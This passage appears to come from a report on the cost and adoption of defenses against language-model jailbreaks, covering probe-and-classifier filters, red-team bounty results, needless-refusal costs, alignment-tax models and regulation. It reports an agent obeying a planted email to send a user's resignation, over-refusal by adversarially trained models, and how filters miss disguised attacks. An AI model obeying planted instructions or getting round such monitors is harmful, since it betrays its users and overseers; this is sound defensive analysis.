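At that point the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cost, so the researchers replaced it with a probe. An activation probe is a tiny classifier that reads the guarded model's hidden states, like the one Zou and colleagues compared with circuit breakers. The model computes those states anyway to write its answer, so the probe adds only a weighted sum for each token:

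$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b.$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of hidden-layer numbers at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights, and a high score $z_t$ indicates harm. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, computing the score takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe trained equally on every token would learn to treat those as suspicious too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, and then weight each position in the loss by

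$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau=1$, the value they used, a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The harmless opening of a harmful answer therefore has almost no influence on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty. Both the averaging and the weighting made the probe better at catching stored attacks.

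In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system decides using a combined score, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combined score works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The classifier's work on that 5.5% accounts for nearly all the remaining compute. The system needs about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the earlier cascade.

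Its compute is 3.5% of what the first generation used. If the first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the new one adds about

$$0.035\times 23.7\%\approx 0.8\%.$$

This conversion is approximate because the 3.5% is relative to a rebuilt version of the first system, which guarded a different model, and the 23.7% is a ratio of prices, not of operations. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a figure of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, which is close enough. A developer may also run several filters at once, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the figure at close to 5% of running costs for some models.

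### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic tested each version by paying outsiders to break it (red-teaming). Participants tried to find one strategy that would get the guarded model to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000. Language models graded the answers against checklists made from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. A strategy that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

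| Version | Compute relative to the first generation (%) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

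Compute fell by more than 96% with no sign of a loss in robustness. It is less certain that robustness improved, because the counts are so small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The later systems probably faced a harder test, because the program now gave participants sample questions with the grading checklists and offered more money for a universal jailbreak.

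An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system turned up one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Bounty hunters are not the most capable attackers, however. They found no universal jailbreak that got the cascade to answer all eight questions in full, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Even a successful attack may get worse answers from the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied two of the attacks on first-generation filters to graduate-level science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Success rates don't measure this loss of quality, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one might lose less.

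### Refusals are a recurring cost too

The new system had a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The rebuilt first generation refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The cascade without probes refused slightly less than the final system.

Even so, 0.05% is one exchange in 2,000, and it changes the comparison with adversarial training, which also has a recurring cost if the trained model refuses harmless requests. If training costs the seller $a$ per exchange in lost business and the filter costs $f$ in compute and lost business together, training becomes cheaper after

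$$n^*=\frac{T}{f-a}$$

exchanges, and never does if $a\ge f$. MixAT made Llama 3 8B refuse about one more request in 170, assuming that 1% of requests sound dangerous. Suppose each needless refusal costs the seller $v$. Training then costs $0.0059v$ per exchange, while a filter that adds 1% to the price of a 6.7-cent exchange and refuses 0.05% of traffic costs $\$0.00067+0.0005v$. If $v$ is more than about 12 cents, training costs more on every exchange, and no amount of traffic makes it the cheaper choice.

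The example is rough and favors the filter, because Anthropic's filter covers a few kinds of weapon while MixAT trains a model to refuse many kinds of harmful request. A filter with the same range would refuse more. Still, the example shows that refusals can easily be a larger expense than compute, and that adversarial training is only partly a one-off cost, because the refusals continue after training ends.

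A filter can also send a request to another model rather than refuse it. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, a French article on an Anthropic model of late 2026, reports that some cybersecurity requests that the filters block go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The customer gets a weaker answer rather than none, which lowers $v$.

### Google's probes and OpenAI's 16%

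Google reached a similar design for a harder subject, requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect these requests, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. They note that checking every request with a language model as capable as the guarded one could double the cost. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as such a check. Their cascade, which consults Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe is unsure, cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made slightly fewer errors, though the margins of error overlap.

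The probes use little compute, but they were not easy to build. A standard design that worked on short prompts missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones. Training on long prompts fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers instead changed the design so that the probe scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. This version, trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of the attacks.

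The researchers' chosen probe missed 42% of attacks written to disguise the request, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34%. The probe also flagged about 7% of harmless questions about security. These results are much worse than Anthropic's, probably in part because a request to attack a system can look almost the same as a request to defend one. A filter that adds 1% to compute and works well against questions about weapons may therefore need far more compute, or refuse far more requests, in a subject where ordinary customers ask similar questions.

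OpenAI disclosed in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That compute went to Safety Reasoner, a language model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content complies. Generating that reasoning takes much more compute than producing a single score, but OpenAI can change the policy without retraining. It often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy use of the tool, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are.

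OpenAI limits the compute and delay that Safety Reasoner adds in two ways. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. In some cases the review also runs alongside the answer, so the user doesn't wait for it, and OpenAI can still step in if the review finds a problem.

If safety reasoning takes 16% of total compute, it adds 19% to the compute used for everything else, not far below the 23.7% that Anthropic's researchers considered a limit on deployment. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI doesn't define "total compute", the 16% is a maximum, and the tool also checks images and video. Still, the 16% figure shows that a large developer has been willing to devote a double-digit share of compute to safety reasoning at launch, at least for a while.

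### Where a filter can't replace training

A filter works only while the developer controls the computer that runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it without any filter. So can someone who steals the weights of a private model. Either user can also leave out a probe, since its parameters are separate from the model's. OpenAI's safeguard models are open-weight filters, and OpenAI lets other developers decide how, "if at all", to use the models' classifications.

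Adversarial training, unlike a run-time filter, is part of the model itself. It gives some protection against people who use an open model without modifying it, and against outsiders attacking a product that a business has built on one. It offers little against a skilled person who has the weights, who can fine-tune the refusals away or change the model's internal numbers without limit. The second method broke every adversarially trained model that Xhonneux and colleagues tried. Training is therefore the only one of the two defenses that the developer of an open model can be sure is present, although it is weak.

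A configuration error can also leave traffic on the developer's own computers unfiltered, though it can't remove what a model learned in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic models through a setting that disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges.

Where the developer does control the model, it can use both defenses, and an attack has to get past both:

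$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{model complies})\times P(\text{filter misses}\mid\text{model complies}).$$

If training lowers the chance that an attack gets a harmful answer from the model to 10%, and the filter misses 5% of those answers, 0.5% of attacks succeed. The costs of training and filtering add together, since the filter has to check all traffic however well the model refuses.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added on a sample of their red-teamers' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training lowered this to 14%. Adding a prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and an answer classifier reduced it further to 0.5%. The sample understates the value of safety training, because people wrote those prompts to defeat a model that already had it. The comparison did not include adversarial training, so how much a more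 robust model would add behind a good filter is still an open question.

A filter is also quicker to update, because a developer can retrain it without touching the model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that building robustness into the model itself risks side effects on its performance and makes it harder to patch. When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 after its suspension in 2026, it added a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak behind the suspension in over 99% of cases.

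Developers can use what filters catch to improve the next round of training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes passing flagged problems to the fine-tuning teams, who can change the rewards used in training. Some monitoring happens only after the model replies, such as the method in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which has Claude assess each conversation. This takes little compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the most serious ones. It can't block an answer that the user has already read, but it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

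## The argument that cost decides adoption

Researchers have made adversarial training and run-time filters much cheaper, partly in the hope that more developers will then use them. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, whose training runs cost $3 to $20, write that for their approach to be adopted, it "needs to be accessible and cheap". They had in mind organizations that adapt someone else's model, but many people make the same argument about the largest AI companies. It runs as follows:

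1. A safety method costs the developer something in compute, capability, customers or time.
2. Much of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as the victims of a crime that a jailbroken model would have assisted.
3. A rival can skip the method and offer a cheaper or more useful product.
4. Customers move to the rival, so a company that keeps paying loses business until it gives up the method or shrinks.
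5. Only cheap methods therefore survive competition.

Steps 1 and 3 are hard to dispute when no law requires the method. Step 4 is less certain because it depends on customers noticing the difference and being able to switch easily. "Cheap" in the conclusion can only mean cheap compared with what the company itself gains, so a company could keep using an expensive method if it earns enough from it.

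### The alignment tax

The cost in step 1 is the alignment tax, which *The case for a negative alignment tax* measures relative to the cost of building an unaligned system. An aligned system is, roughly, one that does what people intend. In a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If aligning a system destroys all its performance, the only choices are an unaligned system or none.

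In a talk published in 2020, *Current work in AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways to deal with the tax: companies and governments can be willing to pay it, or it can be reduced. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, reducing it means either advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or making existing algorithms easier to align. Lowering the cost of adversarial training is an example of making existing algorithms easier to align. The five-step argument is, in effect, that competition prevents companies and governments from being willing to pay the tax, so the only option left is to reduce it.

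Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts in a December 2022 blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, including researchers' time, compute and payments to the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release.

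For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike guessed that the development tax was 5% to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of this tax didn't depend on the model's size. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3, and reusing code and data later cut it to about three months.

Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra compute a model needs at run time to make up for the performance it lost. If the aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four tries on 10% of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but under this definition it is 30%, because those tasks would have needed one try anyway.

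This measure suits wrong answers better than needless refusals, because extra compute can't easily recover an answer the model refuses to give. If an adversarially trained model refuses a harmless request 99% of the time, it will still refuse all of four independent tries about 96% of the time.

Some of Leike's reasons for wanting low taxes apply even without competition. Customers value a weaker model less, high development costs discourage investment, and every day of delay loses sales. Competition adds to the pressure, and Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for models sold to software developers, who can easily switch suppliers. He gave OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as a possible example. It launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, but he noted that the products also differed in other ways, so the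 example is weak evidence.

### When a developer adopts

The argument implies a condition for adoption. A developer that cares only about its own returns uses a safety method when

$$G>C_{\text{compute}}+C_{\text{capability}}+C_{\text{customers}}+C_{\text{delay}}.$$

$G$ is the developer's private gain, which includes avoided scandals and lawsuits, customers who want a safer product, and employees who prefer to work for a careful company. The costs are compute and other development spending, the money needed to make up for lost capability, the profit from customers who leave, and the sales lost to delay. If a customer leaves because the model got worse, the loss should count only once. The developer's comparison of $G$ with the costs leaves out $E$, the benefit to outsiders. Adoption is good overall when $G+E$ exceeds the costs, so the worthwhile methods at risk of going unused are those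 whose costs lie between $G$ and $G+E$.

Besides costing money, adversarial training can take compute away from other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides a company's compute among customers, capability research and safety research. If the company has no spare capacity, using more compute for safety means worse service for customers or slower capability research. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models a company that spends half its compute on capability research. Moving one percentage point of compute out of that research delays the company's goal by 0.11 months, or about three days. Moving a tenth of a point, which is a generous estimate for adversarial training, delays it by about eight hours.

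Suppose two similar companies are each considering a method with a private gain of 2 and a cost of 5. Of the 5, 1 is for compute and delay and 4 is profit from customers who go to the rival if only the rival skips the method. A second method has the same private gain but causes few needless refusals, so no customers leave and the cost is only 1. The payoffs to one company are:

| Method and choice | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
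|---|---|---|
| Cost 5: adopt | 1 | −3 |
| Cost 5: skip | 4 | 0 |
| Cost 1: adopt | 1 | 1 |
| Cost 1: skip | 0 | 0 |

With a cost of 5, each company gets 3 more by skipping than by adopting, whatever its rival does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Both companies therefore skip and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had adopted. With a cost of 1, each gets 1 more by adopting, whatever the other does, so both adopt.

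The decision changes when the cost falls below 2, so cutting it from 5 to 2.5 or from 1 to 0.01 has no effect. In this example, making compute free would reduce the cost of the first method only to about 4, and both companies would still skip it. Large savings in the compute needed for adversarial training may have had equally little effect on companies that pretrain their own models, since even a single R2D2 run typically takes well under 1% of pretraining compute. The savings matter more to a university group or a small business, for which a $200 run repeated many times is a real expense.

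### Amodei's prisoner's dilemma

The first half of the table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting but both do worse than if they had cooperated. Dario Amodei applied the idea to run-time filters in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that Anthropic added filters that detect and block answers related to biological weapons because all models can be jailbroken. For some models, the filters make up close to 5% of the total cost of inference (running the model for users). Some other companies have filters too, but nothing requires any company to keep them. Amodei fears that companies will remove them to save money, and he calls this a negative externality (harm to outsiders) that no single company can solve.

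Companies have a real but modest financial incentive to remove their filters. If a company spends 50 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue, removing the filters saves 2.5 cents. If it has more demand than computing capacity, the freed capacity could bring in about 5 cents of extra revenue. Both amounts are below the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive, and newer filters cost less. Amodei predicts what companies may do but gives no evidence that any company has removed its filters because of their cost.

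Filters are easier to abandon than adversarial training. A company that switches off a filter starts saving money at once, but it cannot recover the compute it has already spent on adversarial training. Cost becomes a reason to skip that training again only when the company prepares its next model.

A prisoner's dilemma and a negative externality need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would be better off if all of them kept their filters, so they have a reason to agree on a standard. But if the whole cost of 5 in the example were compute, two companies that both adopted the method would each lose 3, and they would rather agree to skip it. An industry standard would then fail even if every company could be trusted to follow it, because only outsiders would want it.

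Amodei thinks voluntary standards and evaluations by outside bodies, such as government AI security institutes, may help. Ultimately, he expects governments to have to act, first by requiring companies to be open about their practices and later, as evidence of specific dangers becomes clearer, by passing narrowly targeted laws. He thought the time for such a law on biological weapons might be close. A law that requires filters removes a company's choice, while transparency can only change it indirectly, for example if customers or employees leave when they learn that the company has dropped its filters. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

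### Confining the cost to risky tasks

The argument usually assumes that a company pays the tax on everything its model does. It could instead use an expensive safeguard only where a failure would be catastrophic. If a safeguard makes a task $k$ times as expensive, a fraction $f$ of the work needs it, and sorting the tasks adds a fraction $s$ to the cost of all work, the total overhead is

$$s+f(k-1).$$

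If a safeguard makes tasks 100 times as expensive but covers only 0.1% of the work, it adds 9.9% to the total cost, plus the cost of sorting out which tasks need it. A company could identify its most critical tasks, such as changes to a major corporate database. It could also arrange its work so that few tasks are critical, as businesses do when they let only a few employees use the bank account. Two-stage filters already limit the more expensive check to a small share of cases.

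This is a good answer for safeguards that run alongside a model, but 9.9% is still close to the level that Leike feared could drive customers away. At ten times the cost per task, the overhead would be 0.9%, well below that level. Sorting is also harder for jailbreaks than for bank transfers, because an attacker tries to make a dangerous request look ordinary. A safeguard has no effect on requests that the sorting misses.

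The effects of adversarial training are harder to confine because it changes the model that answers everyone. A company could keep two versions of the model and send only suspicious requests to the more robust one. Ordinary customers would then keep the more capable model, but biologists and security engineers would get most of the needless refusals, and a rival could try to win those customers.

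Some uses can tolerate a much higher tax because the model isn't for sale. Leike considers using AI to do alignment research. If the research would otherwise cost 1% of what a new AI system costs to develop, a 1,000% tax raises that share to only 11%. He concludes that a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable for this use, depending on how much work is needed.

### Customers who pay for robustness

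Step 2 may understate the private gain. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that divide their compute between performance and safety. Company $i$ produces safety

$$s_i=A_i\,X_{s,i}^{\alpha_i}\,p_i^{-\theta_i},$$

where $X_{s,i}$ is its compute for safety, $p_i$ is its performance, $A_i$ is its skill at making systems safe, and $\alpha_i$ determines how much extra compute helps. A high $\theta_i$ means that a better-performing system is harder to make safe, so the tax is high. The tax can be low or even negative if only safe systems sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but often crashed.

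Language models have had a negative alignment tax in one respect. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But he notes that the comparison left out the tax from content restrictions. Following instructions is also useful to every customer, while resistance to jailbreaks is useful mainly to businesses that offer a model to the public.

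Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models such businesses and counts adversarial training among the methods they might pay for. One provider sells a model to several competing firms. A travel agency, for instance, might suffer if its chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

$$c=a+\frac{b}{(k+n^{\rho})^{\beta}}.$$

Here $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, $b$ measures the damage from accidents, $k$ is the amount of safety data the firm adds, and $n$ is the provider's safety data (plus one, for the model's basic safety). The exponent $\rho$, below 1, reflects that the provider's data is less relevant to the firm's own tasks, and $\beta$ determines how fast accidents become rarer with more data. If each unit of data costs the firm $\lambda$, the firm adds data until the total $k+n^{\rho}$ reaches

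$$k_m=\left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)},$$

where $A$ now measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs. If the provider has already supplied that much, the firm adds none.

In this model, safety rises gradually as costs fall, without the sudden switch in the two-company example. With $\beta=1$, making safety data 100 times cheaper increases the amount a firm wants by a factor of ten and cuts both its losses from accidents and its spending on safety to a tenth. Multiplying the damage from accidents by any factor has the same effect on the amount of data as dividing the data's price by that factor, so fines can increase the amount just as cheaper methods do.

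Competition can encourage firms to invest in safety, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. Tsoy finds that the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. But the provider may invest too little, because it pays for safety training before it negotiates fees, and the firms keep part of the benefit.

Tsoy's model gives a good reason to expect some spending on robustness, but only against harm to the customer. It leaves out catastrophic risks. A customer who wants a jailbreak for a serious crime wants less robustness, and the victims aren't customers. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful, but adversarial training has often caused needless refusals.

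Recruiting may add to a company's private gain from adopting a safety practice. Amodei wants AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. He also doubts that copying Anthropic's practices would be enough. This pressure can work only for practices that outsiders know about, so transparency laws can help by making practices public.

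### Rules that bind every rival

If a law makes both companies in the example adopt the method that costs 5, each gets 1 instead of 0. Neither can take the other's customers by skipping the method, so most of the cost disappears. Competing companies can keep using an expensive method if they all have to use it, so step 3 of the argument fails.

Companies might not need a law if a disaster would ruin them too. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and getting too far ahead of safety research risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, both hold back, and in between either outcome is possible, depending on what each expects of the other. For two equally advanced firms, going only as fast as safety research pays better than racing forever if

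$$\lambda^{\text{eff}}\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

Here $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$ is the effective rate of disaster while racing, $g$ is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and $\alpha-\beta$ is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If profits grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, the effective rate of disaster has to be at least 10% a year. Even then, each firm may be tempted to race.

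A jailbreak that helps someone commit fraud falls far short of that level of harm, so the threat of shared ruin is a poor reason to expect spending on ordinary jailbreak defenses. It might be a better reason to expect spending on defenses against jailbreaks that help with biological weapons. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a lead before its rival responds. Secretly weakening a safeguard should cause a similar problem.

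Gan's racing model illustrates how much a common rule could change companies' decisions. Three companies compete for a prize, and each counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates. In the main scenario, a company accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least 0.083. An industry choosing one speed for everyone would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025. If a safety measure took a month and lowered the hazard by 0.02, it would be worthwhile for the industry, but every company would skip it. The 0.083 figure depends on an assumption, since Gan set the strength of the competition so that companies would spend half their compute on capability research. That choice affects the size of the result more than its direction.

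A badly placed rule can reduce safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a company that makes a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. A simple case of their model shows the problem. Let the two split the revenue so that each receives an amount equal to the product's final safety level, and let each pay the square of the safety it adds:

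| Rule | Safety added by model maker | Safety added by adapter | Final safety | Profit of model maker | Profit of adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Model must reach 0.6 and final product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The weak rule lets the model maker stop spending on safety, because the adapter now has to make up the difference. When the rule covers both companies, safety and both companies' profits rise. Each had ignored how its safety work benefits the other, and the rule commits both to doing more of it.

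This result depends on the model's assumptions about costs and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, which includes competition among the adapters, a minimum standard never lowers total investment in safety, although a very strict one reduces profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Both papers also assume that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the standard. That is a strong assumption for jailbreaks, because a model's measured robustness depends heavily on which attacks the tester tries.

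Rules also cost some companies more than others. If most of the development tax doesn't depend on a model's size, as Leike thought, a small company pays about as much as a large one and has less revenue to cover it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that rules like those Amodei proposes would burden new companies and protect established ones such as Anthropic. The objection applies to filters too, since Anthropic already pays for them and its rivals might have to start. This is a reason to exempt or subsidize small developers, but the externality remains. A national law also can't reach foreign companies that don't sell in the country, or people running a model they have already downloaded.

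Governments can instead pay part of the cost. In the two-company example, a subsidy of slightly more than 3 for using the method would make adoption each company's best choice whatever the other did. Jensen and colleagues warn against simply giving one company cheaper compute. A very large subsidy makes that company so dominant that it has room to be careful, but a modest one can reduce safety because its rivals take more risks to catch up. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen suggests that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

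### Cheap methods that crowd out better ones

A cheap method can make the world less safe if developers choose it over a stronger one. Suppose a strong method has a private gain of 2.5 and costs 1.5, for a net gain of 1, so a developer would adopt it. Then someone invents a weaker method with a private gain of 1.5 and a cost of 0.1. Switching to it raises the developer's net gain to 1.4. Adding the strong method on top would bring at most another 1 for a cost of 1.5, so the developer won't use both. Outsiders lose whatever extra protection the strong method gave them.

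A cheap jailbreak defense could easily displace a stronger one. A buyer who sees only a model's good results on known jailbreaks has no reason to pay more for protection against attackers who adapt. Buyers and regulators can reduce the problem by testing with attacks the developer didn't choose and by setting standards for results instead of methods. Displacement isn't inevitable, since developers who would have done nothing may adopt the cheap method, and those who already have a strong one may keep it.

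A related danger is that cheap adversarial training creates false confidence. Suppose attackers can always jailbreak a model, but a filter blocks all but 5% of its harmful answers. Adversarial training then halves the jailbreaks that succeed against the model, so 2.5% of attacks get past both defenses. If the company decides the model is now safe enough to run without the filter, 50% succeed.

A fully informed company may also undo part of a safety gain. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies didn't change their speed. But they respond to the lower danger by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing canceled 26% to 34% of the benefit. These figures come from an invented scenario about loss of control, so they are weak evidence for the size of any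 such effect for jailbreaks. But most of the gain remained, which suggests that making safety easier to achieve is usually still worthwhile.

Cheaper compute, unlike a cheaper safety method, also makes performance cheaper. Jensen and colleagues find that when rivals are identical, cheaper compute reduces safety if $\theta>\alpha/\beta$, where $\beta$ now determines how much performance grows with compute. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, a company that doubles its compute for both safety and performance raises its safety level by 41% if $\theta=0$, leaves it unchanged if $\theta=1$, and lowers it by 29% if $\theta=2$. Falling processor prices therefore don't guarantee more safety, even though they make every adversarial training run cheaper.

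### When the methods don't work well enough

Cost can't explain why a company declines a method that would do it little good. Let $v$ be what complete protection against jailbreaks would be worth to the company, and let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the attack success rates before and after training. If the gain is proportional to the reduction, then

$$G=v(p_0-p_1).$$

For MixAT with GCG on Llama 3 8B, the at-least-one rate fell from 90% to 15% in its developers' tests, but only from 100% to 77% in tests by Hu and colleagues. If $v$ is 10, the gain is 7.5 in the first tests and 2.3 in the second. A company that expects to lose 3 from needless refusals would adopt the method if it believed the first result and skip it if it believed the second, whether the compute cost 0.5 or 0.005.

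Amodei's account of Anthropic's filters fits this explanation better than it fits the cost argument. Anthropic didn't think training alone was enough, so it added filters, which are an expense for as long as it runs the model. A company that cared only about saving compute would have stopped at training.

The cost argument can account for part of this objection. A developer can make any model robust by training it to refuse everything, but the model then loses all of its performance. So "it doesn't work well enough" often means that it doesn't work well enough at an acceptable cost in refusals and lost capability. If cost is defined this broadly, the argument is hard to refute, but it also predicts little, because any decision not to adopt a method can count as proof that the method cost too much.

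The narrower claim, that compute decides adoption, makes testable predictions. If it is right, companies should favor the methods that use the least compute, drop compute-heavy safeguards when competition increases, and take up adversarial training soon after it comes to need less compute. If effectiveness matters more, they should use filters that work, even if these need a lot of compute, and pass over unreliable training that needs little. If law matters more, safeguards should spread when governments require them, whether or not their compute needs have fallen.

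## What developers have done

The argument that only cheap safety methods survive competition implies that developers will adopt cheap methods and avoid or abandon costly ones. Two kinds of case would count against it: developers ignoring a cheap method that works, or a company adopting a costly safeguard that no law requires and keeping it while its rivals go without. Defenders of the argument could reply that the ignored method worked badly, or that the costly safeguard paid for itself. A case is therefore informative only with some evidence of why the company made its choice.

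The public record also understates how often companies drop costly safeguards, because they announce when they add a safeguard but seldom when they remove one.

### Cheap and adopted: agents that ignore planted instructions

Large developers have disclosed more about adversarial training against prompt injection, a related attack, than against jailbreaks. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, but in a prompt injection it is someone else, who hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for the user.

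Google DeepMind researchers described in May 2025 how they defended Gemini. In their test, Gemini read a user's emails, including one from an attacker who wanted it to send out private information, such as a passport number. Attack programs wrote this email and revised it based on how Gemini reacted. The researchers first tried defenses that leave the model unchanged, such as warning it about untrusted text. Some of these stopped fixed attacks but did much worse once the attack programs adapted to them. For Gemini 2.5, the researchers fine-tuned the model on attacks the programs found, pairing each with a correct response to the user's real request. The attacks then succeeded less often, and the researchers saw no significant loss on ordinary tasks. They still recommend combining this training with other defenses because it did not make the model immune.

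OpenAI described a similar system in December 2025 for the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning. It drafts a prompt injection, a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacker revises the draft. In OpenAI's example, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to their boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on attacks that had worked and released it to users. This is a slow form of adversarial training, in which each round produces a new release. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* cites OpenAI's warning that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

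Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding Claude for recognizing and ignoring instructions planted in simulated web pages. An adaptive attacker still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser about 1% of the time, which Anthropic considered a meaningful risk.

None of the three companies published what the training cost. Most of the expense is probably the staff who build the attackers and the simulated inboxes and websites. The training should also cause few needless refusals. The agent only has to carry on with the user's task, and it rarely has a good reason to obey a stranger's email. (There are exceptions, such as a user who asks it to follow the setup instructions in a file.)

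These cases fit the cost argument, but they can't show that low cost was the reason for adoption, because companies also gain unusually much from preventing prompt injections. A prompt injection harms the company's own customers, who will leave if its agent leaks their emails. The victim of a jailbreak is usually somebody who never bought anything from the company.

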